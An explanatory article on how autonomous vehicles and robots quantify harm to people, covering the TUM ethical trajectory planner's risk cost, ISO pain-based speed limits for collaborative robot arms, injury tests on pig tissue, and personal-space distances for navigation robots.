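In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) estimate each road user's risk of injury under every plan. Their cost function accounts for both the size of these risks and how they are distributed among people. The planner that Halder and colleagues built scores every collision the same, regardless of who is hurt or how badly. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the TUM paper in 2023.

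In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving left increases the risk to the car's own passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Nobody has broken a rule and probably nobody will get hurt, but the car still has to choose a position in the lane. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that a car should minimise the overall risk but preferred to ride in one that put their own safety first, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to make cars that move closer to the cyclist.

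### From candidate plans to a choice

The planner starts by generating candidate plans for the next two seconds, combining various sideways shifts with various speeds along the road. A neural network predicts where everyone nearby will be, giving each future position as a bell-shaped distribution around the likeliest point. The part of that distribution that the car's own body would cover is the probability of a collision at that moment. The planner multiplies it by an estimate of harm between 0 and 1:

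> risk = probability of collision × harm

A cyclist in danger one second from now is usually in the same danger a tenth of a second later. Adding up the risks of successive moments would count that danger many times, so the planner takes the highest risk at any moment in the plan as the cyclist's risk.

It then sorts the plans into four validity levels. The checks include whether the car can physically follow the plan, whether it would hit anything, and whether the risk exceeds a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. Only the plans in the highest level that contains any go on to the cost function. The car carries out the cheapest of these for one time step and starts again. When at least one plan has passed every check, the cost is:

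> total cost = risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost

Harsh acceleration raises the comfort cost, and slow progress raises the mobility cost. When no plan passes, the planner ignores both costs and compares the plans on risk cost alone.

### Estimating injury from a change in velocity

Harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change each party's velocity. For two road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, whose directions differ by an angle α, the change for A is:

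> Δv of A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is their relative speed, and the fraction in front of it gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500 ÷ 1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's changes by 75 ÷ 1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s.

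A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, converts the change in velocity into harm:

> H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of US road accidents. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last coefficient, c_area, depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side because the driver's side is more often occupied, so the researchers made the two sides symmetrical. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

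The curve gives the probability that the crash causes an injury of MAIS 3 (serious) or worse. Multiplying this by the probability of a collision gives the probability that the plan seriously injures that person. The model has no separate term for death. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly decline to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits somebody for life. They wanted the model to rest on relations that hold whatever one's ethics, such as faster crashes doing more damage.

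That choice treats death and a serious injury from which someone recovers as equally bad, because both count as one injury of MAIS 3 or worse. The curve also flattens at high speeds. With invented coefficients of c₀ = 5 and c₁ = 0.4, and c_area left out, the harm to the pedestrian would be 0.23 at 10 m/s, 0.93 at 20 m/s and 0.998 at 30 m/s. Her chance of surviving may be very different at 20 and 30 m/s, but if the car could no longer avoid her, braking from 30 to 20 would barely reduce the harm the planner calculates.

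The curve also has a smaller error at the bottom, where it never quite reaches zero. Geisslinger expects this not to matter, because two objects at a standstill don't collide. But when a car hits a pedestrian, the velocity of its passengers also barely changes, so the formula may overstate the harm to them in those crashes.

### Four terms in the risk cost

The risk cost is a weighted sum of four terms. The first, which comes from utilitarian ethics, is the average of everyone's risks. The second is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. The third, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, is the greatest harm anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision. The fourth is a discount on the risk of people responsible for the danger.

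Because the worst-case term leaves out probability, it would normally outweigh the others. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise it to a power of at least 1. Powers above 1 shrink any number between 0 and 1, so at a power of ten, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.001.

The dissertation uses three invented choices between two options to show why no single term would do. Each option puts two people at risk:

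| Option 1 | Option 2 | Term that favours option 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, no risk for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | Average risk |
| Certain harm of 1.0 for each | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, no risk for the other | Equality |
| Certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each | Worst case |

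Geisslinger suggests that many people would find option 2 more intuitive in every row. A cost function that weights the three terms equally selects option 2 in the first two rows. In the third it selects option 1, which has a total of 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.25, against 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 for option 2, so combining the terms doesn't remove the problem.

The third row is even odder under the planner's definition of harm. If a harm of 0.6 is a 60% chance of serious injury, option 1 gives the two people chances of 60% and 50%, while option 2 gives each of them 50%. Option 2 is better for one person and no worse for the other, yet the worst-case term favors option 1. The term makes sense only if a higher number means that injury is both more likely and more severe, which Geisslinger does assume.

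The equality term can also make the planner prefer a plan that puts someone at more risk without benefiting anyone. Suppose one plan puts risks of 4 and 1 in a million on two people, and another puts risks of 4 and 3 in a million on them, so the worst case is the same. The first plan has an average of 2.5 and a difference of 3, for a total of 5.5. The second has an average of 3.5 and a difference of 1, for a total of 4.5. With equal weights, the planner would choose the second plan because its total is lower, even though it triples one person's risk and does nothing for the other. In any scene, raising the safest road user's risk towards the others' lowers the weighted total if equality has more than half the weight of average risk. The 2022 paper used equal weights in its simulations. The dissertation's weights, 0.53 for average risk and 0.12 for equality, avoid the problem.

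### A discount for responsibility

Each road user also gets a number r, at least 0 and less than 1, for their responsibility for the danger. The planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside that area, that road user is responsible, as when a cyclist runs a red light. A driver who hits another car from behind is also responsible. Motor vehicles always get at least a small r, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic.

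The planner then subtracts r times that person's risk. (The formula printed in the 2022 paper repeats the average-risk term at this point, but the text makes clear that the responsibility term belongs there.) As the paper defines the terms, it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. With ten road users and an r of 0.5, a cyclist's risk R would add R ÷ 10 and subtract R ÷ 2, and the car would score better by endangering him. The dissertation recognises this danger and divides both, so that the two terms together become:

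> average of (1 − r) × R over all road users

Because r is always below 1, nobody's risk can count as a benefit in this average, but the equality term can still make a plan score better for endangering someone. With the dissertation's weights, this happens to the cyclist who ran the red light if he is also the safest person in the scene and r is above about 0.55.

Geisslinger acknowledges that people may see the discount as a punishment, but he prefers to describe it as a duty to avoid collisions, which right-of-way rules already impose. The 2022 paper adds that the discount may discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. It also concedes that running into the road carelessly differs from running into it to save one's life, and that the car can't be expected to tell the two apart.

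### A limit that gives way

The planner rejects a plan above the maximum acceptable risk only if some other plan is below it. A car behind a slow cyclist can usually stay there, so the limit can forbid dangerous overtaking. When a child runs into the road, every plan may exceed the limit, and the car then takes the one with the lowest risk cost. If the limit were a hard constraint, the car would have no plan in that situation. A hard limit of zero risk would keep it from ever driving off, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The drawback of the flexible limit is that the planner forbids nothing absolutely, not even a plan that will probably kill someone.

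Geisslinger demonstrates the limit on a simulated country road, where a car is stuck behind a slow scooter and trucks are coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the time it would lose outweighs the risk in the cost function. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though nobody has programmed a rule about overtaking or safe distances. But if the plans cover only one second instead of two, the planner can't properly assess the risk of overtaking and may drive into a danger it didn't foresee.

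The 2022 paper sets no value for the limit and leaves that to public debate. Geisslinger says the one in ten million in the scooter example is only an illustration. In *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues try to derive an accepted risk by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport. They also allow for ethical and psychological effects on whether people accept the technology. They base their approach on the approval of medicines, where regulators weigh a drug's risks against its benefits.

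The dissertation tests four limits in 2,000 simulated scenarios, adding up the harm from every accident. Without a limit, the total was 15.21. It fell to 14.13 with a limit of one in 1,000, to 13.32 with one in 10,000 and to 12.00 with one in 100,000, but rose again to 12.73 with one in a million. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which the other vehicles follow fixed paths and never brake, so a car that slows or stops out of caution may be hit from behind. These figures therefore can't show what the limit should be on a real road, where each car would also make thousands of these two-second plans a day.

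### Who gained and who lost

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their shared-risk planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which has no risk terms. They ran all three on the same 2,000 scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others made dangerous by hand. For every group, the 100 highest risks were greatest under the standard planner. The car's own highest risks were similar under the other two planners, but everyone else's, especially those of pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the shared-risk planner.

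The equal weights were only an example. For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the average weights from an online survey with 247 usable responses, mostly from young men in Germany. Average risk got 0.53, the worst case 0.35 and equality 0.12. He also ran each term alone. The harm totals below separate pedestrians and other unprotected people from the remaining road users, who are mostly in cars and trucks:

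| Planner | The car itself | Unprotected people | Other road users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared risk, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

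Compared with the selfish planner, the shared-risk planner cut the harm to unprotected people by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the car itself rose by 0.51, and harm to other road users rose by about twice as much, 1.07. Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the car, which leaves out the larger increase for other road users. Total harm differs by only 2%, so the choice between these two planners is almost entirely about who gets hurt.

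Minimising average risk alone did nearly as well for unprotected people and slightly better for everyone else. The worst-case term, which has about a third of the weight in the survey, did little better alone than no risk terms at all. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from counting everybody's risk, and the additional principles contribute little. But by the formula, a total of 15 corresponds to only about 15 serious injuries, so a few accidents could change the order of the closer results.

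The simulation also left out the responsibility term, because the other traffic never reacts and every collision would therefore be the car's fault. Its results can't be used to predict accident rates, since the scenarios are much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. According to TUM (2023), the software had run only in simulation when the paper came out, and road tests were planned with a research vehicle called EDGAR. Anyone can repeat the simulations with the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with a graphics processor and ten parallel processes.

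According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. Rawls's principle, for example, is clearly used in a new context, since he proposed it for the basic institutions of a society and not for single decisions on the road.

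The principles also sometimes conflict. Geisslinger compared where the car would be after two seconds if it followed only average risk, only equality or only the worst case. The positions were usually close, but for every pair of principles they were more than 15 metres apart in some scenarios. He defends combining the principles on the grounds that each goes wrong by itself, as the three invented choices show, and that a European Commission expert group recommended combining several. A weighted sum always produces an answer when the principles disagree, but the answer depends on the weights, and someone who rejects one of the principles has no reason to accept that answer.

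### Risk from the other driver's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. They describe a self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead of her. The car has tracked her all along, so it estimates that the risk is low. She didn't know it was there, so the manoeuvre seems dangerous to her.

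They say that Geisslinger and colleagues ignore both this difference in knowledge and the difference in how badly a collision would hurt each side. The first criticism is fair, because the collision probabilities come only from the car's predictions about others and don't reflect how well others can predict the car. The second is hard to reconcile with the harm formula, which gives the pedestrian a velocity change of 9.5 m/s and the car 0.5 m/s, and has a separate curve for unprotected people.

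Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner calculates two risks for each pairing of the car with another road user. The first is based on the car's uncertainty about what the road user will do, and the second on the road user's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic setting minimises the first risk, an altruistic setting minimises the second, and a collective setting minimises their average. All three settings also penalise the car for straying from its intended path and speed.

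The three settings were tested in 683 scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 from recordings of a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one lowered every other road user's risk cost by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain the others were about the car. The car's own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put far more risk on the car without consistently protecting the others much better than the collective setting did.

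The collective setting can make the car more or less cautious than the egoistic setting, depending on how well other drivers can predict it. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second vehicle when they were less certain. Over all the merges, the car travelled about 2% farther than under the egoistic setting when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, and about 1% less far when it was high.

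Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set other road users' uncertainty about the self-driving car by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario, because models of how people predict such a car are still at an early stage. The percentages measure the quantities that the planners were minimising, not crashes or injuries, and a planner that includes other people's risk in its objective can be expected to lower that risk. If the driver in the blind-spot example is startled but stays in her lane, she has suffered distress but no injury. She might instead swerve into another car, but the simulated drivers never react, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a fright would cause a crash.

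## Robot arms limited by pain and injury data

The Munich planner bases its harm estimates on American road accidents, which suits a machine that weighs a tonne and a half. A robot arm on an assembly line is far more likely to bruise a forearm, pinch a finger against a bench or cut a hand with the part it is carrying. Few of these injuries would reach MAIS 3, the lowest severity the Munich harm curve includes, and crash records contain little about them. To measure the effects of such contacts, engineers have pressed probes into volunteers until it hurt, or dropped weights on pigs' feet and examined the wounds, and both methods produce a top speed for the robot.

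### Pressing on volunteers until it hurts

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its pain-based limits in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage. In 2025 it copied them unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) reconstruct where the limits come from and how they are converted into a speed. They note that the 2025 standard no longer uses "collaborative" to describe robots, only applications, since an arm with rounded edges becomes a different hazard once it holds a knife.

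Many of the numbers are based on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began at each place. ISO also drew on earlier German recommendations about forces that carry a low risk of minor injury.

A robot that bumps into somebody usually pushes for only a fraction of a second, and tissue tolerates a brief load better than a long one. ISO therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except at the skull, forehead and face. The Mainz researchers tested only slow, sustained pressure, so the doubling is based on other evidence. Zanella and colleagues cite studies from 1995 and 2003 to support it.

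A sample of one hundred healthy adults represents a factory's workforce reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to care home residents, who may have thin skin and brittle bones. ISO acknowledges that its data are limited and may need revision. Zanella and colleagues point to newer experiments that measured pain in actual collisions, or that recorded both the onset of pain and the most pain a volunteer could bear. Those experiments also give a statistical spread for each part of the body, while ISO gives a single figure.

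### From a force to a speed

A controller can't directly choose the force of an accidental collision, but it can choose the arm's speed beforehand. To relate force to speed, ISO models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass with which it acts at the point and in the direction of contact. The other is the effective mass of the body part. The spring represents the flesh between them and has stiffness k.

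The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The flesh compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part along, until both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed:

> common speed = m_robot × v ÷ (m_robot + m_human)

At this moment the flesh is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. The pair now has less kinetic energy than the robot had on arrival, and the difference has gone into the flesh:

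> energy in the flesh = ½ × m_robot × m_human ÷ (m_robot + m_human) × v²

A spring that pushes back with a force F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at the pain limit, gives the highest speed at which the robot may arrive:

> v = (F ÷ √k) × √(1 ÷ m_robot + 1 ÷ m_human)

ISO's derivation of the limit assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which all the lost kinetic energy goes into deforming the tissue. Zanella and colleagues show that the limit doesn't need this assumption, because the force peaks before the hand either bounces off or stays against the robot.

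For the hand and fingers, ISO uses a sustained force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 4 kg and the hand is free to move. The force limit for brief contact is 280 N, and the square root of 75,000 N/m is about 274, so the formula gives a speed limit of 280 ÷ 274 × √(1/4 + 1/0.6), or about 1.4 m/s. At that speed, the robot has about 4 joules of kinetic energy. Only about half a joule goes into compressing the hand, by nearly 4 millimetres, and the rest remains as motion.

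A hand lying against a bench cannot recoil. This is equivalent to giving it infinite mass in the formula, so 1 ÷ m_human becomes zero. The robot may also keep pressing, so the sustained limit of 140 N applies. The permitted speed is then 140 ÷ 274 × √(1/4), or about 0.26 m/s. This is less than a fifth of the speed permitted when the hand is free to recoil, and the loss of recoil accounts for more of the reduction than the lower force limit does.

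ISO's method for sustained contact lowers the force limit but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, as if it could still move away:

| Contact with a hand, 4 kg robot | Force limit | Mass of the hand in the formula | Top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief, hand free | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| Sustained, ISO's method | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 0.71 m/s |
| Clamped, hand cannot recoil | 140 N | infinite | 0.26 m/s |

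In this model, a robot hitting a trapped hand at 0.71 m/s would exert a peak force of about 390 N, nearly three times the limit the calculation started from. Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO's method may underestimate the danger of clamping, especially for the neck, arms and hands, which are light and would normally absorb much of a blow by moving. They recommend treating the body part's mass as infinite wherever a person might be trapped.

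### What the robot has to know to go faster

ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of its load. For the Franka Emika Panda, the arm Zanella and colleagues use as their example, this gives about 5.5 kg without a load. But effective mass changes with the arm's pose and the direction of impact, much as a person's outstretched arm is harder to push back along its length than to knock sideways. The fixed estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. In some poses it is too low, and the robot then exceeds the pain limit even though its software calculates that the contact is within the limit.

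Zanella and colleagues calculated the Panda's effective mass for many positions and directions and averaged the resulting speed limits. For brief contact without clamping, they got 2.2 m/s for a hand, 1.5 m/s for the chest and 0.22 m/s for the face. (The hand limit is higher than the 1.4 m/s above partly because the Panda's effective mass is below 4 kg in most poses. Their results also imply that they used a force limit of about 400 N, presumably one based on ISO's pressure limits.) Using the fixed mass and assuming that clamping is always possible lowers the hand limit to 14% of its average, or about 0.3 m/s.

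A robot that can't tell what it is about to hit has to assume it will hit the face. With the fixed mass, this limits it to 0.15 m/s if the person can recoil and 0.10 m/s if they might be trapped. The lower limit is about a twentieth of the average for a free hand, so most of the slowdown from pain-based limits comes from the robot not knowing which part of the body it will hit. Zanella and colleagues report that most factories accept the slow speed because tracking people reliably is still difficult and smaller firms prefer a simple, cheap installation.

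The permitted force also depends on the area of contact. The tabulated forces assume that the robot touches no more than 1 cm² of skin. At the same pressure, a contact of 2 cm² permits twice the force and hence twice the speed. A narrow gripper concentrates the force, so a designer who fits one to the arm ought to lower the limit.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two unfenced robot arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron, at an electric-motor factory in Pohang, South Korea. A laser scanner monitors the area around them. When somebody enters an outer zone, the arms drop below conservative speeds consistent with ISO's force limits, and they stop if somebody enters an inner zone. The arms made 108 motors in a little over five hours. Each motor took 159 seconds on average, excluding safety slowdowns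 and stops, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

The formula's pressure thresholds don't account for heat, and the hot tip of a soldering iron can burn a hand at any speed. The inner zone, which is a hard constraint on distance, has to prevent burns instead.

### Dropping weights on pigs' feet

Data on blunt contact are also of little use for a robot holding a screwdriver or a sheet of metal. ISO's pressures come from contact areas of at least 1 cm², and it advises avoiding edges and corners. In *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), published four years before ISO's specification, Sami Haddadin and colleagues reported about 270 tests in which they dropped weights with tips of various shapes on pig tissue. They graded the wounds by medical criteria and drew risk curves relating the robot's mass and speed to injury for each shape.

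Their controller applies the curves while the robot is moving. It calculates the effective mass at each point on the arm or tool that might hit a person, uses the curve for the shape at that point to find the highest acceptable speed, and slows the planned movement if necessary. The same arm can move faster with a rounded gripper than with a screwdriver, and faster in a pose that puts less mass behind the tip.

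Haddadin later worked with Robin Jeanne Kirschner and others on the hand, the body part that collaborative robots touch most often. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg on the dew claws of pigs, small toes that don't normally carry the animal's weight and are similar in structure to human fingers. The claws lay on a support and could not recoil. The impactors were a right-angled wedge, the corner of a tetrahedron and a metal sheet 1.5 mm thick, all with the sharpest burrs removed.

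After 351 impacts, the researchers concluded that a robot can probably avoid causing open wounds and injuries to muscle and bone if it moves at 0.5 m/s or less. A light enough robot might reach 1 m/s. To try out the method, they had a real arm push a screwdriver into claws in front of a wooden wall at 0.1 m/s. Sixteen good hits left eight imprints. With a circuit board at 0.2 m/s, all 13 hits left imprints. None of the hits in either test broke the skin. Because both speeds were far below 0.5 m/s, the trial shows how to use the data but hardly tests the threshold.

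Hands are usually free to move, and *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a rig with two pendulums built for that case. One carried a pig's foot and was weighted to behave like a human forearm or a whole arm. The other represented the robot and struck the foot straight on. Of 720 impacts, 333 cut the skin and another 19 went through to tendon or bone. Fourteen of those 19 happened with the whole-arm weight. That fits the two-mass model, in which a heavier body part recoils less and absorbs more of the energy.

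In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), Kirschner, Huber and colleagues used a copy of the rig for 1,080 glancing impacts at 45 or 70 degrees to the skin (90 degrees is straight on). At these angles, the tip slid along the foot and sometimes scraped it, an injury the earlier tests had not produced. Impacts caused more than an imprint 11% of the time at 45 degrees and 19% of the time at 70.

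| Test | Impacts | Speeds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pig claw, unable to recoil | 351 | 0.2 to 2 m/s | Open wounds seem avoidable at 0.5 m/s or less |
| Pig foot, free, struck straight on | 720 | 0.25 to 2 m/s | About half cut the skin or went deeper |
| Pig foot, free, glancing | 1,080 | 1 to 2 m/s | About 15% cut or scraped the skin or went deeper |

The glancing blows caused fewer than a third as many open injuries per impact as the straight hits, although no glancing blow was slower than 1 m/s. A designer who doesn't know the angle in advance should therefore assume a straight hit, as Kirschner and colleagues also recommend for free contact with the hand.

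They also converted the results into energies, using the full kinetic energy of the pendulum that represented the robot. In the glancing tests they saw no cuts or scrapes up to 0.78 joules with the corner, 1.10 with the sheet and 2.68 with the wedge. For a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg, these correspond to speeds of 0.62, 0.74 and 1.16 m/s. All three are below the 1.4 m/s that the pain formula for blunt contact allows for a free hand, so a robot carrying sheet metal at that speed could cut someone. The energy thresholds for straight hits are less than half as high, which would lower the speed for the corner to about 0.44 m/s.

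The threshold for the corner is less certain than its two decimal places would imply. The lightest pendulum with that tip had an effective mass of 1.43 kg, and the slowest test was at 1 m/s, so Kirschner and colleagues did not test energies much below 0.7 joules. A few cuts occurred even at the lowest settings. The researchers call for gentler tests before anyone relies on the figure, and they note that their thresholds are fifth percentiles, which do not rule out injury.

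### Wounds or forces

Kirschner and colleagues record wounds against mass and speed for practical reasons. To show that a robot respects a force limit, a company needs special measuring devices and repeated trials, and it has to stop production for new measurements whenever somebody changes the program. Mass and speed are available to the controller before any contact, so a list of permitted combinations can go straight into the software.

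They also found that force was a poor guide to injury. In the tests on claws that could not recoil, the corner left imprints at an average of 197 N, cuts at 496 N and bone injuries at 796 N. The standard deviations were 192, 391 and 531 N, so a blow of 400 N could plausibly belong to any of the three groups. The researchers found no pattern in the forces from the glancing tests and left the force data for those tests out of the paper.

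The instruments may explain part of that failure. The force sensor in the glancing tests took 300 readings a second, so a contact that lasted a hundredth of a second would yield about three. Kirschner and colleagues also suspect that the short contact time contributed. The tests on fixed claws used a sensor more than 30 times faster and still gave scattered results, though they combined many masses and three places on the claw.

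Energy doesn't cleanly separate harmless impacts from injurious ones either. At 70 degrees, the middle half of the uninjured feet had taken between 3.0 and 8.6 joules, and the middle half of the feet with wounds needing first aid had taken between 3.9 and 14.7 joules. The shape of the tip and the spot it hits evidently matter a lot. So the case for energy rests more on convenience than on proof that it predicts wounds better than a well-measured force.

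Another advantage of measuring injury rather than pain is that researchers can observe it without asking people how it feels. Zanella and colleagues explain that thresholds for structural damage vary less from person to person than reports of pain do. But there are hardly any data on mild injuries in living people. Most of the older thresholds concern skulls and necks, and come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain also begins at a lower load than injury, so a pain limit provides a safety margin that an injury limit lacks.

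That margin depends on the object being blunt. When Kirschner and colleagues dropped the same impactors on 39 chicken drumsticks, the corner cut the skin at an average of 78 N, well under ISO's 140 N limit for a human hand. Chicken skin is thinner than human skin, so the figure doesn't apply directly to people. But a force limit based on blunt probes can't be relied on to prevent cuts, which is why ISO also limits pressure.

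Tests on pig skin, by contrast, may underestimate the risk to people. The skin is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand, and slaughterhouses treat it with heat. Kirschner and colleagues write that heat makes the skin tougher, while Haddadin and colleagues had earlier regarded scalded skin as the conservative choice. If Kirschner and colleagues are right, a robot arm moving at a speed that leaves a pig's foot intact might still cut a person. The 2026 paper assumes that human thresholds will be no higher than the pig's, so its figures are best read as upper limits on what is safe, and designers should stay below them by some margin. The size of that margin is still unknown because the researchers have not tested human tissue under these conditions.

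The claws match human fingers better on bone damage. The sheet damaged the claws' bones at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N. In an earlier study that closed a car window on fingers from human corpses, most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 N, but outliers began at as little as 291 N, about twice ISO's sustained limit for a hand.

Dead tissue also can't clearly show a bruise, so an impact that would bruise a person's hand may enter the database as harmless. The researchers also excluded the joints of the claws from the drop tests, although a robot could easily hit a worker on the knuckle. They recorded only three impacts for each combination of mass, speed, shape and place, so an injury that occurs in one blow out of five would be missed about half the time.

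### The lawsuit against Figure AI

In November 2025 a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a US federal court. According to CNBC, he alleged that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that one robot had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had fired him for poor performance, called his allegations falsehoods and said it would discredit them in court. Both accounts date from the start of the case, and neither is an independent measurement.

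ISO's limits stop at the onset of pain, far below what would fracture a skull. In Zanella and colleagues' example, a Panda that might hit a face has to move at 0.15 m/s or slower. But ISO 10218-2 is a standard for industrial applications, so it doesn't automatically apply to a humanoid in someone's kitchen. Such a robot also weighs much more than a Panda and can fall over. The two-mass formula covers a moving arm that strikes a person, and a whole robot falling on someone would need a different calculation.

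### What the limits grade

Kirschner and colleagues sort injuries into five classes, adapted from ISO's general standard for machine safety. S0 means no visible injury, S1 a minor wound that needs first aid, S2 a reversible injury that needs a doctor, S3 an irreversible injury such as an amputation, and S4 death. Pain that subsides belongs to S0, so everything the Mainz researchers measured falls into the same class as not touching the person at all. ISO's pain limits have the opposite problem, because they forbid everything above them equally, whether it leaves a thumb sore or crushes it.

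In use, each approach sets a single limit. A controller based on pain data keeps the robot below the pain-onset threshold, and Kirschner and colleagues propose keeping it below the boundary between S0 and S1. Below either limit, a light touch and a nearly painful one count the same, so a robot rewarded for fast work will run at the limit whenever somebody is near.

Moving more slowly than the pain limit requires could add little time. In the two-mass model, halving the speed halves the peak force and cuts the energy to a quarter. A 4 kg arm moving half a metre past a free hand at 1.4 m/s, the speed at the pain limit, takes about 0.35 seconds, and half the speed adds another 0.35 seconds. Suppose, with invented weights, that each second adds a penalty of 0.01 and a blow at the pain limit adds 1, with weaker blows penalised in proportion to their energy. If one movement in 100 hits the hand,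 halving the speed lowers the expected contact penalty by 0.0075 and adds 0.0035 for time, so the robot slows down. If only one movement in 1,000 hits the hand, the contact penalty falls by only 0.00075, so the robot keeps its speed. If the robot only had to stay within the pain limit, it would move at 1.4 m/s in both cases.

The example also needs the chance of a collision, which the ceilings leave out. ISO's formula is based on what would happen if the arm hit somebody now, so it gives the same speed for a worker asleep in a chair and one reaching into the robot's path. For factory robots, zones like those in Pohang are a rough substitute for the Munich planner's collision probabilities, and some of the controllers that Zanella and colleagues review relax the energy limit as the distance to the person grows.

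The limits also apply to each contact separately, so a robot that nudges a worker's forearm 500 times a shift complies if every nudge stays just below the pain-onset threshold. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO's standards don't cover the strain, discomfort and overuse injuries that prolonged or repeated contact can cause, for instance when a person and a robot carry something together.

The injury data could support a graded penalty. Kirschner and colleagues report the probability of each type of wound for ranges of mass and speed, and a designer could multiply those probabilities by the chance of contact and by a weight for each type of wound. The 2026 paper's thresholds assume that even a paper cut is unacceptable, but the paper suggests this might change if roboticists came to tolerate unlikely, superficial cuts. The ban on injury would then become a risk threshold, and designers would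 face the difficulties of adding up small risks across a fleet.

Pain would be harder to grade in the same way, because contacts with the same energy can cause different amounts of pain. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain and the ball causes little or none, but a single penalty curve for energy would treat them alike. The Mainz thresholds don't provide a curve for pain either, because they mark only the point at which it began. A designer can use them to determine that 150 N on the hand is too much for sustained contact, but not how much worse 130 N is than 30 N.

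## Navigation robots that pay a cost for coming too close

The limits for robot arms concern contact, but a delivery robot in a hospital corridor may make people press themselves against the wall even if it goes for years without touching anybody. Designers of such robots give them a penalty for entering people's personal space, and many use distances proposed by the anthropologist Edward Hall.

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone reaches to about 0.45 metres, the personal zone, for friends, to about 1.2 metres, and the social zone, for strangers and business, to about 3.5 metres. Everything beyond that is public. Hall worked mainly from middle-class Americans in the north-east and warned against applying his figures to everyone else. He was also describing the distances people keep from each other, so roboticists later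 had to test whether people want the same distances from a machine.

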